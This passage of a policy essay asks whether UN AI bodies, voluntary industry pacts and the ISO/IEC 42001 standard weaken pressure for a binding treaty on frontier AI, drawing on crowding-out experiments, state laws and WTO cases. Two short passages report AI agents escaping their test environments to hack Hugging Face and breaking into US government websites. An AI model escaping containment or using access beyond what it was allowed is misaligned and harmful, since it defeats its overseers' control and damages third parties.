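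The Dialogue is an empty institution by the definition Dimitrov uses. Strictly, the Panel is too, but a scientific body has good reasons to stay out of policy. The Panel's members also serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution does not require governments to approve what they write. Governments do approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which is how Saudi Arabia could remove the map.

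One paragraph of the resolution allows the Dialogue to produce more than a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 session are to hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings would fall far short of binding duties, but they would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

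### What the bodies had done by December 2026

More than 3,000 people attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to put building AI skills and resources first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

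In January, the Center on International Cooperation had proposed a testing framework that would have included thresholds at which developers must disclose information. The co-chairs' summary was much more general. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise for development, unequal access to the technology, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these would restrict a frontier model, but a first meeting of 163 delegations over two days was unlikely to produce such a restriction whatever its mandate.

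The Panel's preliminary report found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in length about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. In September the Panel described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the account came out just as world leaders were gathering in New York, where 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI.

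An institution built to prevent treaties would need to reassure people that somebody is dealing with the problem, and a report on escaped agents seems likely to alarm them. The Dialogue's long list of participants and agreeable summary could reassure them more easily.

### Whether anyone cites them to block proposals

By late 2026, institutions built to prevent treaties would have had several proposals to block. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI in September. At the Security Council the next day, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared way to report AI incidents and for international agreements on safer technology (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados,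 Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026) reports this request and a call for greater openness about near misses.

The main opponents of international control of AI rejected it openly. President Trump dismissed it at the General Assembly as a "globalist scheme" and promised to encourage the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance". 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls and talks to proceed by consensus. None of these arguments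 depends on the Panel or the Dialogue, and governments willing to refuse international control in public have little need to build institutions as a way of avoiding it.

Secretary-General Guterres has made the opposite, incrementalist argument, treating the Dialogue as a reason to go further. On 24 November he told the Security Council that governments must use the two bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and to work towards the framework, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

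| | UN Forum on Forests | Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | The United States, which opposed a treaty | Advisers to the Secretary-General | Advisers to the Secretary-General |
| What does its mandate exclude? | Power to make policy | Policy recommendations and military AI | Binding decisions and military AI |
| Do governments cite it to block proposals? | Yes | No clear case by December 2026 | No clear case by December 2026 |

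On this evidence, neither AI body looks like a decoy, although the Dialogue's mandate is of a sort that could let governments turn it into one. The last row is the least certain, because governments may have used the argument in private negotiations and nobody has yet interviewed AI diplomats as Dimitrov interviewed forest and climate negotiators.

China's position could also either help or hinder a treaty. At the November meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged support for the UN as the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). If China wants the UN to write rules, its position helps a treaty. But if a smaller group of countries proposed binding limits first, China could use the same phrase to insist that they wait for a forum that cannot adopt binding limits.

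The next substantial evidence should come in 2027. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May, after Guterres has left office, and the General Assembly takes up the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins that September. The talks on "common understandings" will show whether governments let the Dialogue discuss verification or limits on frontier models, or exclude those subjects as military. The decision on whether to renew the Dialogue may be even more informative. People at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that it is currently due to meet only once more, although the resolution calls for yearly meetings. The forest forum would become a much closer precedent if the United States began to defend the Dialogue while telling other governments that it made Guterres's framework unnecessary.

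## Whether voluntary rules weaken the demand for law

A weak institution can deflect pressure for a treaty only if people accept it as a substitute. Dimitrov's interviews show that diplomats offered such a substitute, but not whether it satisfied anyone who had wanted a treaty. Other researchers have tested this more directly by telling some participants about a voluntary or mild measure, then comparing their support for a strict law with that of participants who weren't told. Most of these experiments are about the environment, and their results conflict.

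### Experiments that found crowding out

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict regulation by adopting modest rules themselves. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, a modest voluntary programme made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The results for officials and activists matter most for treaties, because officials write treaties and activists do most of the campaigning.

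Three behavioural scientists found that a milder government policy crowded out support for a stronger one. They asked people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them. This nudge put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In some experiments, one group decided only whether to adopt the tax, while another could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Anyone who chose both counted as a supporter of the tax, so adding the nudge did not have to reduce support for it. In other experiments, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied.

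| People in the experiment | Strict policy | Milder policy | Support for the strict policy alone or first | Support with the milder policy available or first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| 800, half of whom read more about the tax's costs | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 72% | 63% |
| | Carbon tax, costs stressed | Green energy nudge | 46% | 38% |
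| 802 | Carbon tax, costs stressed | Green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| | Carbon tax, costs stressed | Retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 61% | 43% |
| | Higher social security tax | Retirement savings nudge | 59% | 41% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 76% | 59% |
| | Higher social security tax | Retirement savings nudge | 64% | 54% |

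Three of the smaller differences (72 to 63, 46 to 38 and 64 to 54) could be due to chance, but the average effect across the environmental experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, a moderate loss of support. A nudge about retirement savings left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Expertise also did little to prevent the effect among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced public policy.

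In a last experiment, with 757 people, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. It was 72% when they explained that the nudge would cut few emissions, and 73% when they explained that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed about the same. So a government might be able to adopt a weak AI standard without losing support for a treaty, provided it was frank about how little the standard would do.

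*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) found a similar effect from people's own efforts. In surveys of more than 14,000 people in Japan, Werfel asked some to report how they had saved energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Those people were less likely to support a higher carbon tax, apparently because they felt that enough was already happening. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a New Zealand experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Those who read about the importance of individual action became less supportive of climate policy for farming.

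### Experiments that found little or the opposite

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real company pledges. In the first, some people learned about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste, and some learned whether the company supported or opposed a bottle-deposit law. The promises had no significant effect on support for the law. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but did not make it any better at persuading people to take its side.

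In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to shift as possible. They chose insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which few people have fixed views, and included an environmental group's praise for Walmart's voluntary efforts. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or a seventh of a standard deviation. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, a belief associated with more support.

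Kim and colleagues also repeated the part of Malhotra and colleagues' experiment in which a whole industry took voluntary action. They found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points. This weakens the case for crowding out, because whole-industry action had produced the strongest effect in the original study.

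Company action can also make a law seem more normal or more practical. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that company announcements about practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs could raise support for laws requiring them, though the effect depended on people's politics. A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management found that the chance to invest in climate-friendly funds did not reduce support for climate regulation, according to changemakr.asia's *Sustainable investors more likely to engage on climate policy*.

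*Moderating spillover* retested whether thinking about their own behaviour reduces people's support for climate policy, and found that it rarely did. Support dropped only if, among other conditions, the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of an AI treaty, because a limit on frontier models would mostly burden a few companies. Voters might still see the limit as a burden on themselves if they came to expect cheaper medicine or better software from the next model.

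The results may conflict partly because the nudge experiments asked people to decide on both a cheap alternative and a costly policy, whereas Kim and colleagues only told people what a company was doing. Voters are in something like the first situation when a minister answers a treaty proposal by suggesting a testing standard, and closer to the second when they read that a standard exists. If this explanation is right, a standard most weakens support for a treaty when the treaty's opponents offer it as a substitute.

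### When a voluntary measure is credible

Switzerland offers a useful comparison because its voters decided in 2020 whether Swiss companies should be legally responsible for harm to people and the environment abroad. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,564 people on the same question. About 60% supported state intervention at the outset. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible voluntary initiatives reduced it substantially.

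In the actual referendum, 50.7% of voters backed the law, but it failed because most cantons voted against it. A weaker law, which mostly required companies to report on their conduct, then took effect. Voters had known this would happen if they rejected the stronger law, so the weaker law may have reduced support for the stronger one. In a vote that close, even the small effects in these experiments could matter.

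The Swiss experiment suggests a trade-off for people who want strict AI laws. A voluntary pact with real audits and public reports would do more for safety than an empty one, but it might also satisfy more of the people who would otherwise demand a law. An obviously weak pact might barely reduce that demand.

However, exposing a weak promise may not restore much demand for regulation. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) reports a survey experiment with 2,112 people in which attitudes changed more than policy preferences did. Kolcava concluded that short-term shifts in public support were unlikely to restrain companies. The correction in the nudge experiment worked better, perhaps because people saw both policies and could revise their choice at once.

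### What survey answers can show about a treaty

Polls measure how many people support a policy, but a government responds more to the people who will vote or campaign on it. Suppose 65 of 100 voters favour a treaty on frontier AI, and 10 of them care enough to change their vote over it. If a voluntary pact persuades 11 of the other 55 that a treaty is unnecessary, support drops to 54%, but the government risks losing as many votes as before. If the pact instead changes nobody's opinion but leads 5 of the 10 to turn to other issues, support stays at 65%, but the government risks losing only half as many votes.

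Most of these experiments would detect the first change and miss the second. They also measure opinion shortly after people read a few paragraphs, whereas a treaty might take years to negotiate. The 1963 test ban seems to have weakened public pressure for a full ban. It is a better guide to those longer effects, but historians can't observe what would have happened over the following decade without it.

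An experiment on AI could combine the best features of these designs. One group would read about recent accidents. A second would also read about the companies' voluntary promises, and a third would read all of this and learn who checks the promises. Researchers could ask separately about support for a national law and for a treaty, offer people the chance to write to their representative, and repeat the questions six months later. Both voters and officials should take part. If the promises reduced support in the second group but not the third, accurate reporting might be enough to prevent crowding out.

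### Voluntary commitments that came before laws

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety commitments from seven AI companies, and others joined later. The commitments included having people inside and outside each company test new models for dangerous abilities. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The commitments were therefore explicitly temporary, but three years later Congress had not passed a law to replace them.

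Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment and development among the features that company policies share. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for changing them.

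Legal duties followed in several places. Negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, and governments gave it final approval on the first day of the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments can't have caused it, but they did help shape how companies comply. Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do so. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks they will not accept, much as companies had promised in Seoul. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind developers that don't sign. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The duties applied from August 2025, and the European Commission could fine companies for breaking them from a year later.

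Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may weaken the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The law makes a company's own promises enforceable but doesn't set their content. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because rivals under commercial pressure might otherwise cut back their safety work. Incrementalists expect this kind of lobbying from firms that already meet a standard.

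New York's RAISE Act is less encouraging. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul praised it as a unified benchmark for the leading technology states. Compatibility was therefore part of the public case for a weaker law, although industry opposition might have weakened it anyway.

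California had a similar history. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing dangerous ones. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, which critics also say about voluntary standards. His objections did not rest on the Seoul commitments.

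The laws that survived were the ones closest to what companies had already promised. This supports the incrementalist prediction that lawmakers reuse voluntary rules, but doesn't show whether those rules made stricter bills harder to pass. All of these laws bind companies rather than states, so a government that enforced them perfectly would still be free to build a dangerous model itself or let a company build one.

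The voluntary commitments did little to determine whether the countries that hosted the Seoul summit passed laws. South Korea and Britain endorsed the same text. South Korea passed a broad AI law seven months later, while Britain's Labour government, which had promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Domestic politics probably explains this difference better than the commitments do.

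### The "morally binding" pact of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball describes it as a four-point plan with no announced means of enforcement in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signing came as calls mounted for tighter controls on powerful AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

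Its main terms call on each company to:

- adopt internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including during training;
- give a team the power to stop models from hacking or entering systems without permission;
- hire an outside auditor to assess these controls;
- have an independent committee of its board review the results.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, confirmed that the reports would go to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives them or can impose sanctions. The audits also do not resolve the objection from Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, that companies define their own oversight. An auditor can find that a company followed its controls carefully even if those controls are inadequate.

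The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the pact in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler and Londono agree that the pact relies on self-regulation but disagree about whether that is a weakness. Someone who prefers self-regulation could even count a lower chance of legislation as a benefit of the pact.

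| Measure | Legal force | Who sets the limit on risk? | Who receives reports? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Each company | The public, through published frameworks | None |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Binding duties with a voluntary code | Each company, subject to review by the Commission | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
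| California's SB 53 | Binding | Each company | The public and the state's emergency services office | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Each company | The public and a new state office | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Voluntary | Each company | A committee of the company's board | None announced |

The Joint Commitment adds a regular outside audit. Otherwise it looks weaker than the Seoul commitments several of the same companies made two years earlier, because its main terms include no published threshold or promise to stop.

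The pact also had little credibility from the start. In the two weeks before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator. Transluce, an outside laboratory, had discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI had missed. If American voters react as the Swiss did, the pact should reassure fewer of them than a similar promise from companies with a clean record would.

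### Whether anyone cites the pact against legislation

In the remarks reporters collected around the signing, nobody quite argued that the Joint Commitment made a bill unnecessary. Zuckerberg said the pact "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the pact leaves room for future federal legislation.

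Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, dismissed earlier proposals for legislation. According to Duball, he said that advancing technology had made a House task force's recommendations obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Neither reason depends on the pact. Trump came closer to citing the pact when he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but he also argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. He had opposed AI regulation long before the signing. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

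One signatory was also seeking a law. Görgen reports that the day before the signing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, John Thune. A company can support both a pact and a bill, but Thune could still use the pact as a reason to delay the bill. A record of those conversations would be better evidence on this question than the speeches at the White House.

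An earlier and more direct example comes from August 2025, when SB 53 was before California's legislature. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have let a voluntary agreement replace a state's legal requirements, though it would not have stopped the bill. Trade policy calls this equivalence. SB 53 as enacted allows something similar only for incident reports, and only where federal rules are at least as strict.

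Companies may soon have a stronger substitute for law to offer. Since July 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that the laboratories would have to create the authority without the government. A working authority with its own staff and reporting rules would be more credible than an informal pact, and legislators would find it easier to accept in place of a public regulator.

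## Whether early AI standards fix a weak baseline

Announcing a voluntary pact can immediately weaken demand for a law. Baseline lock-in takes longer, because firms have a reason to resist a stricter standard only after they have adopted a weak one, trained their staff in it and paid auditors to check it. A stricter standard would then make them start again. ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious AI standard to examine, because firms can already be certified to it and lawmakers have begun to mention it by name.

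### What a certificate covers

ISO and IEC published the ISO/IEC 42001 standard in December 2023. An organisation that follows it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, plan how to deal with those risks, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and information for users. The organisation may leave controls out if it gives its reasons in writing. According to *ISO/IEC 42001* by ANAB, an American accreditation body, the organisation's needs and objectives influence the design of the whole management system.

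A national accreditation body checks a certification company, which then audits the developer. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, explains that the standard requires policies, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool". The auditors therefore read the developer's documents, then interview staff and examine records to check whether the developer follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

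A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (IEC, 2025), sets rules for the certifiers. They may not sell consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management to clients they certify, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation body. But the client still chooses the certifier and pays for the audit. BSI (2025), a British certifier, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, though it has an interest in saying this because it sells accredited audits.

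Suppose a certified developer trains a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. The developer must record the danger, assess the possible harm and decide what to do. It might add a filter, judge the remaining risk acceptable and have a manager approve this. An auditor could object if the developer had skipped the assessment or broken its own policy, but not because the model was too dangerous. The developer could then sell access to the model, publish its weights or train a more capable one.

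A developer could also leave a model out of its certificate. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained in November 2024 covered four named services. A developer could likewise certify the products it sells and exclude its experimental models.

The standard does require developers to commit to meeting applicable legal requirements. If a law banned the release of such a model, a certified developer would have to build the ban into its procedures, and an auditor could check that it had. The standard could therefore help a government implement a limit, though it sets none itself.

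Even then, an audit of procedures can miss a dangerous product. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that a certifier in this position had no general duty to test the implants or make surprise visits. A new EU regulation that year required surprise audits of such manufacturers.

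### How many firms use it

Early standards can lock in a weak baseline only if organisations adopt them, and few seem to have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 so far. ISO's yearly count of certificates first covered the standard in its 2025 edition. *ISO Survey 2025*, from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of that year across all the standards in the count. Three older standards, on quality, the environment and workplace safety, account for about 2.95 million of them, which leaves about 330,000 for ISO/IEC 42001 and all the others combined. BSI (2026) said in April that only a small number of organisations had certificates for the AI standard.

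Many more organisations take ideas from ISO/IEC 42001 than pay to be audited against it. In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026), 36% of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI practices, and 33% named the NIST framework. An organisation that has borrowed a few ideas has much less to lose from a new standard than one that has paid for an audit.

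Roberts and Ziosi list Anthropic among the standard's users, so at least one frontier developer has invested in using it. They attribute the generally low adoption to overlapping guidance from industry groups and government institutes, which left their interviewees overwhelmed by the choice. This confusion is bad for compatibility but makes lock-in less likely, because firms have not yet settled on one standard.

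### Why firms may stay with a worse standard

Economists call it path dependence when early choices, sometimes almost accidental, limit later ones. Suppose a standard's value to a firm is the standard's quality plus 0.1 for each firm that uses it. Sixty firms use standard A, which has a quality of 5, so each gets 11. Standard B has a quality of 8. If all 60 firms moved to B together, each would get 14, but a firm that moved alone would get only 8.1.

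| Firms on B | Each firm on A gets | Each firm on B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | – |
| 1 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 31 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| 60 | – | 14 |

Once 15 firms are on B, a sixteenth gets 9.6 by joining them and 9.5 by staying on A, so the rest have a reason to follow. But the early movers are worse off than at the start until 31 firms have moved. A government could solve this by setting a date on which everyone must switch. A few large customers might also solve it by demanding B from all their suppliers.

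The trap also takes time to form. If only 20 firms use A, each gets 7, and the first to move to B gains. A firm is stuck only once A has more than 31 users. Governments can therefore get a better AI standard adopted more easily while few firms hold certificates.

The 0.1 benefit from each extra user matters just as much. Roberts and Ziosi point out that AI "is not like a rail gauge", because companies' models mostly don't have to work together. If each extra user adds only 0.02, 60 firms on A get 6.2 each, and the first to move to B gets 8.02. The benefit of matching others would have to come from customers and regulators accepting the same certificate, which is the aim of trade-style convergence. Successful mutual recognition would increase the benefit from each extra user and make the standard harder to replace.

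The fact that an old standard is still in use does not prove that its users are locked in. In 1985 the economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in by arguing that typists kept it although a better layout existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that the other layout was better. Firms that still use ISO/IEC 42001 in ten years might likewise do so because it works well for managing paperwork and nobody expects more of it.

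### Adding a duty instead of replacing the standard

A government that wants stricter rules can leave firms on A and add a duty, such as a ban on releasing a model that fails a particular test. If the duty raises quality by 3, the first firm to accept it gets 8 for quality plus 6 from the 60 firms on A, or 14, without waiting for anyone else. The trap disappears because the firm keeps its certificate, its trained staff and its customers' recognition.

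The duty may still cost a firm more than it brings in. If it cost 4, the firm would end up with 10 and would be better off without the duty. Few firms would then adopt it voluntarily, so a government would have to require it of all of them. Governments face a similar problem with each other, since each may want its own developers to escape a limit that binds its rival's developers. Adding a duty removes the cost of switching standards but does not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

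The EU's environmental management scheme, EMAS, shows that a stricter scheme can build on an earlier standard without replacing it. Since 2001 it has incorporated the requirements of ISO 14001 and added others, including a public statement checked by an outside verifier. A firm with an ISO certificate can therefore join without starting again. But EMAS is voluntary and has only about 4,000 registered organisations, while Global ACI reports 739,390 ISO 14001 certificates worldwide.

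A treaty that limits frontier AI would mostly add to existing standards. States could forbid training above a threshold, and developers could keep using ISO/IEC 42001 to organise their work. A standard with its own threshold would be harder to build on, because a stricter threshold in the treaty would contradict it. Management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are too general to create that conflict, unless the law treats compliance with them as sufficient.

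### When trade law favours an existing standard

Article 2.4 of the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments writing binding rules for products to use any relevant international standard that exists or is nearly finished as a basis for those rules, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A trading partner could in principle use this article against rules stricter than a weak standard, which could turn the standard into a ceiling.

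Peru won such a case in 2002, known as EC–Sardines. European rules let only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exported a related Pacific species, which the international food standard allowed sellers to call sardines if the label also gave, for example, the species or country. The WTO's Appellate Body made several rulings that would matter for AI:

- An international standard can be relevant even if its authors did not adopt it by consensus.
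- A rule does not use a standard "as a basis" if it contradicts it.
- The country that complains must show that the standard would be effective and appropriate for the other government's aim.

Peru met that burden because the evidence did not show that European shoppers took "sardines" to mean only the European fish. The EU changed its rules the following year.

Mexico had less success with Article 2.4 when it challenged American rules on meat labels. A WTO panel found in 2011 that the international standard could not serve the American aim of telling shoppers where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Limits on dangerous models look more like this case than the sardines case. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer accept the remaining risk, so it cannot by itself keep a dangerous model off the market. A government with that aim could therefore argue that the standard is not enough to achieve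 it.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade may not apply to frontier models, because it covers goods and developers mostly sell access to these models as an online service. The WTO's agreement on services has looser wording about international standards. Under the goods agreement, a standard also counts as international only if the body behind it is open to all WTO members. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that a dolphin-protection agreement did not qualify because countries could join only by invitation. ISO is open enough to qualify, but a small network of AI safety institutes probably isn't.

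Governments have even more room when they cite security. The agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of product rules, and the WTO's main treaty on goods has an exception for essential security interests. Panels have said they may review how governments use this exception, but that has had little practical effect on the United States. When panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, Washington said it would not remove them. China complained at the WTO that December about American controls on advanced chips, and the controls stayed. The Appellate Body has had no quorum since 2019, so a government that loses a case can often prevent a final ruling by appealing.

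Trade agreements could cause more trouble for verification. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada stops each government from demanding access to a company's source code as a condition of selling software in its market. Regulators may still demand it for a specific investigation or inspection, and each government may take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security. These exceptions look wide enough to accommodate an AI treaty, though a company could use the source code rule to delay a routine inspection not backed by a security law.

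### Laws that reward compliance with a standard

Domestic law can turn a standard into a ceiling more easily. Suppose extra safety work costs a company 3 and cuts its expected damages by 4, so the company does the work. If a law then shields every company that follows a named standard from liability, the company expects to pay no damages with or without the extra work, and it saves 3 by doing only what the standard requires.

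American car safety law once produced a result like this. In 1984 federal regulators issued a rule that phased in a requirement for devices that protect passengers automatically, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other such devices. Alexis Geier, whose 1987 Honda had no airbag, sued the company after a crash. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that her suit could not proceed because it conflicted with the choice the federal standard gave manufacturers. But private standards do not normally block lawsuits in this way, and a court can find a company negligent even if it followed industry practice.

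Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to a company that found and corrected its own violation, if it also followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Lawmakers later postponed the act. The Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, has a similar defence for a company that discovers a violation through its own review. It refers to the "most recent version" of a NIST document, so the conditions for the defence change when NIST revises the text. Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches also keeps its baseline up to date, since companies must adopt a revised security standard within a year to keep their legal protection.

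Businesses would like more laws of this sort. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), suggests that lawmakers treat conformity with a standard as sufficient to meet legal requirements. The ICC accepts that standards are not a substitute for government, and argues that standards bodies can keep standards current by regularly revising or withdrawing them. Its proposal makes sense where a standard covers everything the law is meant to achieve, but for a law against dangerous models, ISO/IEC 42001 would cover only the paperwork.

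### The European Union's unfinished standards

The EU has the most developed system for linking standards to law. A product that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually the safest.

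Authorities can still act against a system that benefits from the presumption. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. It must then require the company to remove the danger, and can have the system withdrawn from sale. But the authority has to find the danger first, and the presumption gives the company an initial advantage in disputing it.

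In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by late 2026, and opened the first draft, on quality management, for public comment.

The European standards bodies could have saved time by relying on ISO/IEC 42001. Roberts and Ziosi report that the bodies will adopt some international standards directly, but that experts judged others inadequate for the AI Act. Management-system standards mostly help an organisation handle risks to its own objectives, whereas the act protects the people an AI system affects. So the bodies drafted a separate quality standard. This is fairly strong evidence against lock-in, because the EU asked for more even though a finished international standard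 existed.

The European standards bodies made ISO/IEC 42001 a European standard in March 2026, according to *March 2026* (2026) by iTeh, a company that sells standards. This doesn't by itself give companies the presumption of conformity, because the Commission would first have to list the standard under the act. A customer who sees "EN" in front of the number might easily assume that it does.

The lack of standards has helped to delay the law. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other guidance were ready, up to a final deadline. Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. The first group of duties will therefore apply 16 months later than planned.

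The delay is good evidence that standards can displace binding rules, though not through lock-in. Officials argued that firms could not reasonably comply without standards that did not yet exist, and nobody claimed that an existing standard was good enough. Some companies also opposed the duties for other reasons and might have won a delay anyway. The act's duties for frontier developers began on time in August 2025, with the code of practice in place of a formal standard, so a legislature that doesn't want to wait can use a quicker substitute.

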